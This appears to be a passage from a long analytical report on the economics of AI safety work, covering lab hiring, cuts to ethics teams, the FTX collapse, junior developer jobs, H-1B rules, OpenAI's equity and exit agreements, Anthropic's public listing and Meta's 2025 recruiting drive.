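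The main reply is that companies pay for safety experiments that universities cannot afford. According to Ifanr, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget needed for safety research on frontier models. A professor in that position may do more for safety inside a company than outside, even while publishing less.

This reply is stronger for some research topics than for others. Researchers cannot test an unreleased frontier model without the company's cooperation. But they can develop better methods for interpreting models without using the largest ones, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be especially well suited to this work. Even when researchers need a frontier model, a company could give them access without hiring them, and they could then report a dangerous flaw without putting their shares at risk.

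## Layoffs, lost funding and fewer junior jobs since 2022

Most researchers who left universities for companies chose to go. Since 2022, however, layoffs, a bankruptcy, a fall in junior hiring and new visa rules have changed the options of many people who had no plans to move. If most of the remaining openings are in capabilities work, these changes could push people into it whatever their values. There is fairly good evidence about who lost jobs or funding, but much less about what they did next.

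### The cuts to ethics teams

Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Dozens of them worked on "responsible AI" or ethics teams, according to *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a Financial Times article reprinted by Creatori di Futuro. These teams looked for bias and other harms in the companies' products. That work overlaps only partly with safety work at frontier labs, where researchers also study dangers from much more capable models.

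Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon laid off about half of its staff. About six members of the machine learning ethics team said they had lost their jobs (Gizmodo, 2022), and AdExchanger (2023) later reported that Twitter had cut the team from 17 people to one. The team had earlier corrected a photo-cropping algorithm that seemed to favour white faces. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, had become a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard by February 2023 (Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

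Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. In a recording that Platformer obtained, a vice-president told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed".

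The team had been studying those products. It warned in a memo that users of Bing Image Creator, which turns written descriptions into pictures, could copy living artists' styles by typing the artists' names, and it proposed blocking such requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began test launches without adopting the proposal. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes general rules, but former members of the ethics team said product designers often had not known how to apply those rules until the team showed them.

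Meta closed two such teams. In September 2022 it dissolved a group of about 20 engineers and ethicists who assessed civil rights and ethics on Facebook and Instagram. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing The Information, that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of its members to its generative AI product team. Others went to AI infrastructure, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and Meta had laid off some members earlier that year.

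This is the clearest case of a shift towards capabilities work, because Meta moved people who had studied harms to a team that built products. But the reports do not describe their new duties, so someone who had tested chatbots for harmful answers might have kept doing that under a different manager.

Comparing the share of ethics staff laid off with the share of all staff laid off is misleading, because companies often make cuts by closing whole teams. Twitter removed 94% of its ethics team. Microsoft laid off about 5% of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, but everyone left in its ethics and society team. A company that closes one team in ten removes everyone in those teams, whatever they work on, and journalists wrote about the ethics teams that closed.

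Companies cut entire technical teams too. When Meta cut 13% of its workforce in November 2022, it removed a 50-person machine learning group called Probability, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*. Some of that group worked on making machine learning more efficient or on using AI to design chips, which is closer to capabilities work than to ethics. Microsoft told the Financial Times that its final cut affected fewer than ten roles and that hundreds of people still worked on responsible AI. The press reports do not establish that companies singled out ethics, because they do not give the share of all responsible AI staff who lost their jobs or the share in other teams that bring in no revenue.

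Some companies that made cuts moved responsibility for AI ethics from separate teams to the people who build products. Amazon's streaming site Twitch closed its AI ethics team in 2023 and made every team working on AI products accountable for bias. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) reports that Twitch also laid off about 15% of the staff who monitored abusive or illegal behaviour. A Microsoft vice-president likewise described shrinking the company's ethics and society team as moving effort into product teams. Specialists in a product team may see a design early enough to change it, but they report to a manager with a launch date, which makes it harder for them to delay a release.

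### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had launched the FTX Future Fund that February, a charitable fund meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's staff resigned during the collapse and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder in the field, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for theoretical work by Lionel Levine at Cornell University. It gave smaller sums to the ML Safety Scholars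 training programme and to a survey on when AI would exceed human performance.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, so other organisations stood to lose tens of millions of dollars. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 review of charities connected with the effective altruism movement, estimated that FTX's collapse also reduced expected future funding by several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes the fund supported.

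Even grants already received were not secure, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover its recent donations. *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary of an independent investigation for the bankruptcy court, says FTX's administrators recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. According to its *Funding from FTX* (2022), it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap.

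People living on individual grants had less protection. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help such grantees with career transitions. Some who lost a grant probably took jobs at AI companies, which were expanding after the release of ChatGPT, but none of these accounts includes a count. A job at a frontier lab would not necessarily have meant moving into capabilities work, since the labs were also hiring safety researchers.

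Safety projects were short of money by the summer of 2023. *Observations on the funding landscape* quotes a researcher, Wentworth, who wrote in July that alignment funders had for years lacked good projects to support, but now lacked money. FTX's collapse was only one cause. By the review's rough estimates, the field had grown from about 20 full-time technical researchers in 2016 to about 300 in 2022, so more people were asking for grants. Open Philanthropy also had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and could not assess every plausible application.

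Other donors have since replaced the lost money many times over. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, 11 times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety in its first six months. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries and wants more frontier lab employees to leave and start safety projects. Lost funding may have pushed some people out of independent safety work in 2023, but new funding now encourages people to enter safety work.

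*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) explains that much of the next wave of AI safety funding may come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of the company's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. If safety nonprofits come to rely on the rest, they will again depend on the fortunes of one industry, and on donors whose wealth comes from companies that the nonprofits may need to criticise.

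### Fewer jobs for young programmers

The United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, according to ADP Research, part of the country's largest payroll processor. The decline since late 2022 has been mainly among young developers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records to track the employment of millions of workers by age and occupation, and compared occupations in which AI could do much of the work with less exposed ones. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a summary of the paper's first version by Sivan, who writes a newsletter on AI.

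Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026, with data up to June. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was then 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. That figure compares the two groups' growth and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if both groups had started with 100 workers and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would be 19% behind at about 89. The gap had widened steadily since the first version, but nothing similar appeared among experienced workers, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

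The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Chandar, one of the three researchers, which found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's monthly household survey. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared young workers using later data from the same survey and found a result compatible with the size of the payroll gap.

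A survey can also miss a real effect if it includes too few young people in the relevant jobs. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) discusses this problem.

Some critics argue that a general hiring freeze could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a company employs 40 programmers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and every year hires ten 22-year-olds as ten others turn 26. If it hires nobody of any age for two years, it will have 20 fewer programmers in that age group and 20 more aged 26 or over, without laying anyone off or deciding that it prefers experienced staff. If technology companies froze hiring more than other employers did, young people in jobs exposed to AI would fall behind for reasons unrelated to AI.

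A firm-level study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also cites, partly answers this objection by tying the decline more closely to AI. It found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in companies that adopted AI, mainly because those companies hired fewer juniors, not because more left. But companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

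Hiring data also show fewer jobs for beginners. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public career profiles to study hiring at the 15 most valuable technology companies and at startups with prominent investors. New graduates made up 7% of hires at the large companies in 2024, and the number hired was down 25% from 2023 and more than 50% from 2019. At the startups, they made up less than 6% of hires, and their number had fallen by more than 30% since 2019. Hiring of mid-level and senior staff recovered in 2024. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that information technology vacancies in South Korea fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% were for beginners.

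SignalFire blames the decline more on the end of cheap borrowing and earlier over-hiring than on AI. It invests in AI companies, so it has some interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it for the first part of the decline. US interest rates rose sharply during 2022, and many companies were already reversing their pandemic hiring when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Early chatbots could not do a junior programmer's whole job, and few employers had reorganised their work around them. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point about timing.

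This explanation is weaker for later years. The gap was still widening in 2026, long after the first layoffs should have corrected the over-hiring, and by then AI tools had become much better at writing code. Interest rates and over-hiring probably account for most of the early fall, with AI contributing more since then. The size of AI's contribution is uncertain because all three affected the same companies.

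The shortage of junior jobs may discourage students from studying computing. Fewer students would mean fewer capabilities and safety researchers some years later. Those who still chose computing might also care more about the subject, if students drawn mainly by the salary were the first to choose something else.

### Where displaced engineers went

None of these studies follows displaced engineers into their next jobs. The payroll study counts the people in each occupation, so it does not show whether young developers missing from its counts joined AI startups, went back to university or became teachers. SignalFire's figures on graduates count the people companies hired, not those they turned away. Many of the young people affected did not lose a job, because no company had hired them.

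The job market may have pushed people towards capabilities work. SignalFire found that large technology companies were hiring more people for machine learning and data engineering while cutting back on product, sales and recruiting staff. Demand for AI roles in Britain grew by 21% between 2018 and 2024, according to an analysis of about 11 million job postings that *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites. An engineer looking for work would have found more openings in AI than elsewhere, though there would have been few junior posts for beginners hoping to work on safety.

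Many AI jobs involve fitting an existing model into a company's product, which does little to advance AI capabilities. Frontier labs employ a small fraction of the people technology companies laid off, and most of those laid off lacked the experience to train a large model.

A researcher could measure how much layoffs pushed engineers into capabilities work by tracing those who lost their jobs in one round, along with similar colleagues who kept theirs, and classifying each person's work three years later. The comparison is needed because many engineers moved into AI after ChatGPT's release without losing a job. If, hypothetically, 12% of the laid-off engineers and 10% of their colleagues ended up in capabilities work, the layoffs would account for only two percentage points. Without such a comparison, the claim that these shocks pushed people into capabilities work is only a plausible inference.

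### Visas that depend on an employer

Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the H-1B is the country's main temporary visa for skilled workers. The employer applies for it. A worker who loses the job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different visa or leave the country. A worker can change jobs, but the new employer must file its own petition. Someone who changes jobs early in an application for permanent residence may also have to repeat part of that process.

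These rules favour organisations that can sponsor staff quickly and reliably. A frontier lab has lawyers to handle sponsorship, while a new safety nonprofit may never have sponsored anyone. An individual research grant, like those the Future Fund gave, provides an income but no sponsor. However, universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas.

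In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation, initially lasting one year, that required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. The government later said the payment did not generally apply to people already in the country who were changing employers or moving from a student visa. The proclamation had no general exemption for universities or nonprofits. The fee is small beside a senior researcher's pay at a frontier lab, but it could equal a junior researcher's yearly salary at a nonprofit. It therefore probably steers researchers hired from abroad towards the richest employers, where most technical jobs are in capabilities work.

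Visa sponsorship also makes it riskier to object to an employer's decisions. Anyone who resigns from a frontier lab in protest gives up income and unvested shares, but an employee on an H-1B visa may also have to leave the US within two months. They face the same risk if the company dismisses them for complaining. Public resignations and petitions may therefore understate how many foreign employees disagree with their company's decisions.

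## OpenAI's equity and the cost of leaving

How much an employee loses by leaving a frontier lab depends largely on when their shares vest, who may sell them, and what the company asks departing employees to sign. Outsiders know a lot about OpenAI's rules on all three, mainly because journalists obtained its exit documents in 2024.

### How shares hold staff

A technology company typically grants a new employee shares that vest over four years. The first shares vest after a waiting period called the cliff, usually twelve months, and the rest vest in instalments. Suppose a researcher receives a grant worth $4 million, and the share price triples over the next two years. The grant is now worth $12 million and half of it has vested, so a researcher who leaves keeps $6 million and gives up $6 million. If the share price had not moved, leaving would have cost $2 million.

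Most of that cost comes from the company's growth. A rival that offered the same researcher a new grant of $4 million over four years would replace the $2 million originally promised for years three and four, but not the $4 million added by growth. If the equity fell in value instead, the researcher might do better by leaving.

The $6 million of vested shares may also be hard to turn into cash before the next tender offer, and the company decides who may take part. In late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI shares. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers must have received their shares more than two years earlier and could sell at most $10 million each. It also reported that former employees would rank behind current ones if the sale was oversubscribed. This gave anyone thinking of resigning a reason to wait until the sale was over.

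### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Employees responded with a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By Monday more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed it, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of that day 747 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

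The staff had a lot of money at stake. In April investors had bought shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that, at the time of the dismissal, a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was planning to buy shares from employees. That deal would have valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million in April could expect to sell them for almost $3 million, unless the company collapsed before the sale.

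Money only partly explains why employees signed. OpenAI had hired so quickly that many signatories probably had few vested shares to sell, although they too would have lost out if the company had collapsed. Some were loyal to Altman. The board also accused him of a lack of candour without giving an example, so employees had little reason to trust its judgement. Peer pressure probably grew during the day, since by evening only about two dozen employees had not signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who says he refused to sign, lost his job the following spring. OpenAI said he had leaked information, and he had also clashed with the company over its security, so his case is weak evidence that employees were punished for refusing to sign.

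The staff also risked little by threatening to leave. The letter said that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, and Microsoft later offered to match their pay. In Hirschman's terms, the staff used voice, and a credible threat of exit made it more effective. The pending sale was probably one strong motive among several, but no survey of the signatories shows how much each one mattered.

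OpenAI's board answered to a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, not investors, and it had the formal power to overrule managers who wanted to move too fast. After November 2023, any director considering using that power had to expect opposition from employees whose savings depended on the company's value. The board's complaint that month was about candour, so the staff who opposed the board were not rejecting safety.

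### The terms for leaving

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The ban was for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, as Futurism noted from the same report. (OpenAI then paid staff in units that carried a share of its profits, which vested much as ordinary shares do.)

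Employees who resign normally lose their unvested shares. Vested shares are pay for work already done, and putting them at risk makes leaving much more costly. In the invented example, the researcher who leaves without signing could lose the whole $12 million instead of $6 million.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published documents that made it harder to believe that he had not known. Departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, according to a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers, though this does not prove that he had read every clause. Those papers gave the company wide powers over employees' equity, including the power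 to keep former staff out of tender offers, which would have left them with shares that were almost impossible to sell.

OpenAI soon told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of those who had agreed to it.

OpenAI's threat to take away vested equity worked without OpenAI having to carry it out. Jacob Hilton, who left in 2023 for the Alignment Research Center, said after OpenAI released him from his non-disparagement agreement that he had signed it only to avoid losing his vested equity. Nobody can know how much criticism these agreements prevented, because they also barred people from mentioning that the agreements existed.

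Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he wrote online that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though the confidentiality agreement he had accepted on joining still applied. OpenAI's later promise implied that he would keep the equity, but he had expected to lose it when he refused. That June he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and asking for a "right to warn" the public without reprisal.

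Anthropic also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. The critic who had brought up the issue knew of no threat to anyone's vested shares.

### The Superalignment departures

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike both left the company in the week of the first Vox report. They had led its Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman, 2024).

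Sutskever left without public complaint. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. But he said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

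OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Quartz's summary of that report added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a member of the team, who said the refusals had blocked the team's work and helped lead several people to leave. A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

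The promise can be read in more than one way. If OpenAI meant to spread a fifth of its July 2023 computing power over four years, the team was due about 5% of that amount each year, which would be a smaller share of OpenAI's total as it bought more chips. On that reading, 1% or 2% is a smaller shortfall than it first appears. The repeated refusals are harder to defend on any reading. The accounts are mostly anonymous, but they agree with each other and with Leike's public statements. A safety team's resources are one of the four signs of safety culture, and outsiders seldom learn this much about them.

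Equity did not keep Sutskever or Leike at OpenAI. Senior researchers may already be rich enough to give up some shares, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, which could offer him new ones. Others followed, including the co-founder John Schulman. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half the staff who worked on long-term risks had left by August. Equity evidently has a limited effect on retention when people seriously disagree with the company and another employer is hiring.

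### Faster vesting and larger share sales

OpenAI has since loosened some of its rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that the company cut the vesting cliff for new recruits from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the cliff. The stated aim, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any equity. The change gives the same protection to a recruit who objects to a product launch in their third month.

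OpenAI probably dropped its equity waiting period more to compete for staff than to encourage dissent. Elon Musk's xAI had shortened its own waiting period that summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue.

Share sales have also grown. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others* (2025). More than 600 people took part, and about 75 of them sold the new maximum of $30 million, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. Those 75 therefore received about a third of the money, and the others averaged roughly $8 million each. Wilson's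 *AI liquidity* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion between them by June 2026.

An employee who sells vested shares still forfeits just as much by leaving. The researcher in the invented example could sell all $6 million of vested shares and would still lose the other $6 million by resigning. But someone with $6 million in cash can do without the rest far more easily than someone whose whole fortune is in unsold equity.

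### Anthropic's public listing

A public listing gives staff more freedom to sell than a tender offer, because they can eventually sell on any trading day without waiting for the company to arrange a buyer. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents. It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. At the offer price of $83, employees' combined holdings were worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026).

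Early recruits pull that average up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. The typical holding is therefore probably nearer $10 million. Much of it is options to buy shares at a fixed price, on average $2.91. At $83 a share, the options were worth far more than any salary a rival nonprofit or university could pay.

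Most of this wealth is still in stock that staff cannot sell. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the remaining restrictions can last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders. Many employees therefore have good reason to stay at least until spring 2027, although Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures on the day of the listing. They also have a reason to avoid alarming investors before then. The share price fell by about 10% over the second and third days of trading, and criticism from inside the company played no part in the fall.

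Anthropic has tried to recruit people who care less about the money. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that it asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. However, a candidate who wants the shares can easily guess the right answer.

### When shares pay for independence

People who have sold their shares are freer to criticise their old employer, work for a small nonprofit, or fund other people's research. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring roughly $53 billion more from the company. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is less certain. Sataua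 (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, noted when Anthropic filed that the pledge was voluntary and revocable.

Not much of this money has yet reached safety work. Many OpenAI employees put shares into donor-advised funds, which must give their contents to charity but have no deadline for doing so. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that many Anthropic staff were thinking first of family homes and help for relatives, while some were thinking of donations worth millions.

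Some lab money and former lab staff support outside scrutiny. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 after leading its policy research, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier labs. Its donors include current and former employees of those labs. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, but when he chose independence he expected it to cost him most of his savings. Jacob Coxon likewise resigned from Anthropic in 2026, two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation.

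Critics who give up their shares are easier to believe, because a former employee who keeps them still profits when the company does well. A donor who plans to fund safety research with Anthropic stock has a weaker conflict of interest, since they can fund more research if the price rises. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but staff cannot do that while sales are restricted.

Unvested and unsaleable shares also discourage employees from objecting during the years when they are helping to build the models and know most about them. The money that would let them afford to object arrives later, and it goes disproportionately to people who stayed. Those people may have fewer doubts, either because colleagues with more doubts left or because their own views changed over time. Former staff with large fortunes could still do a lot for safety research, but this would not replace a warning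 that someone withheld while waiting for shares to vest.

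## Meta's recruiting campaign of 2025

After its Llama 4 model disappointed in spring 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from OpenAI and other companies that were ahead of it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, visited candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes offers that combined large cash bonuses with compensation for forfeited equity. Unvested shares do little to keep employees from leaving if a rival will pay for them.

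### What Meta offered

Meta's largest and best-documented payment was the $14.3 billion it spent in June 2025 on 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In their analysis of the AI industry, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) treat the investment as the price of hiring Wang and the best of his staff.

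Reports of individual offers are less certain, and the most famous came from a competitor. In June 2025, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and even more in yearly pay. A recruit gets a signing bonus for joining, but usually has to stay for years to collect the full pay package. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* that the officer, Andrew Bosworth, made that accusation at a staff meeting, and that some new recruits also disputed Altman's account.

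*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Bosworth told staff Meta had offered some recruits $100 million in total compensation. In the passage that Siegler, a technology writer, quotes from the meeting, Bosworth objected to the suggestion that Meta was making such offers to everyone. His remarks, leaked from a private meeting, are the closest Meta has come to confirming the sum. Both companies had reasons to distort the truth. Altman could portray anyone who left as greedy, while Meta's existing researchers might ask for the same pay. Their median pay was about $400,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025), so a typical researcher would have needed 250 years to earn $100 million. The sum was also nearly six times the median pay of chief executives at large American companies, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at $17.1 million.

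Larger figures come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) cites a report in WIRED of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Bloomberg valued the package of Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's AI models team, at more than $200 million over several years. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) gives a reported figure of $1.5 billion over six years for the researcher Andrew Tulloch, qualified with "if accurate".

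Totals like these overstate what recruits earn if they leave early. Pang left after about seven months. If Meta had spread $200 million evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million by then. The real terms are not public, and Meta may have paid more at the start.

### Who accepted and who refused

In a memo announcing the new division, Zuckerberg named eleven recruits besides Wang and Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company (Jackson, 2025, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). Four of the OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, had signed on the same Friday (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). Meta hired more than 50 specialists over the summer,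 according to The American Bazaar.

Ten days before those four signed, Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*. Afterwards he told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that Meta had hired "a few great people" but had gone "quite far down their list". He did not say who was on the list, so outsiders cannot check this.

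Noam Brown of OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind were reportedly among those who turned Meta down, according to Nolan (2025), in *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly rejected an offer of about $1 billion for her company, Thinking Machines Lab. Meta then recruited members of the lab's founding team one by one.

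These refusals show that researchers valued something about their existing jobs very highly, but not what it was, so they don't prove that principle can outweigh money. Someone who stayed at OpenAI kept shares that might be worth a fortune, and Altman said on the podcast that everyone there would "do great financially" if the company succeeded. Some recruits hesitated because Meta's weak record in generative AI made them doubt its prospects. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published in August 2026, reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to choose their technical approach. A researcher could refuse $100 million for any of these reasons without being worried about safety.

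OpenAI raised pay in response to Meta's offers, and other companies used large bonuses to keep their staff. Even researchers who never spoke to Meta therefore earned more, and would give up more money by leaving for a university or the government. Such high pay can also change who applies. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

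### Recruits who left

Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025). Zhao reportedly threatened to follow them before Meta gave him a new title. Pang also joined OpenAI, which had pursued him for months (Reuters, *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*). Yu resigned in August 2026 to start a company, according to Ifeng's *AI Star Hired by Zuckerberg Leaves to Start a Company* (2026, in Chinese). He did not say what the company would work on, only that the work was vital to humanity's future and neglected by almost everyone.

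Tulloch left in September 2026, less than a year after arriving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant, and that his reasons for leaving were unclear.

Nobody has published a full count of the departures. If only Verma, Knight, Pang and Yu had left, Meta would have lost less than 8% of the summer's recruits after 14 months, which is a low rate. The true rate is probably higher, because reporters follow only the best-known people. Meta also lost existing staff. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Wang.

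### Why pay spreads so widely

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates annual pay at roughly $50,000 for a postdoc, around $1 million for many frontier lab researchers and over $30 million for the best paid. These are ballpark figures, and the highest relies on news reports like those about Meta. By these estimates, the best-paid researchers earn about 600 times as much as a postdoc. A small advantage in ability can produce a very large difference in pay, so the best researchers need not be 600 times better.

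The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It arises when one person's work can reach a huge market and hiring more people does not make up for lower quality. Through streaming, Taylor Swift's recordings can reach any number of listeners, and a fan who prefers her will not be satisfied with two lesser singers. A haulage company, by contrast, can replace one excellent driver with two average ones, and each driver can move only one load at a time. In US data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

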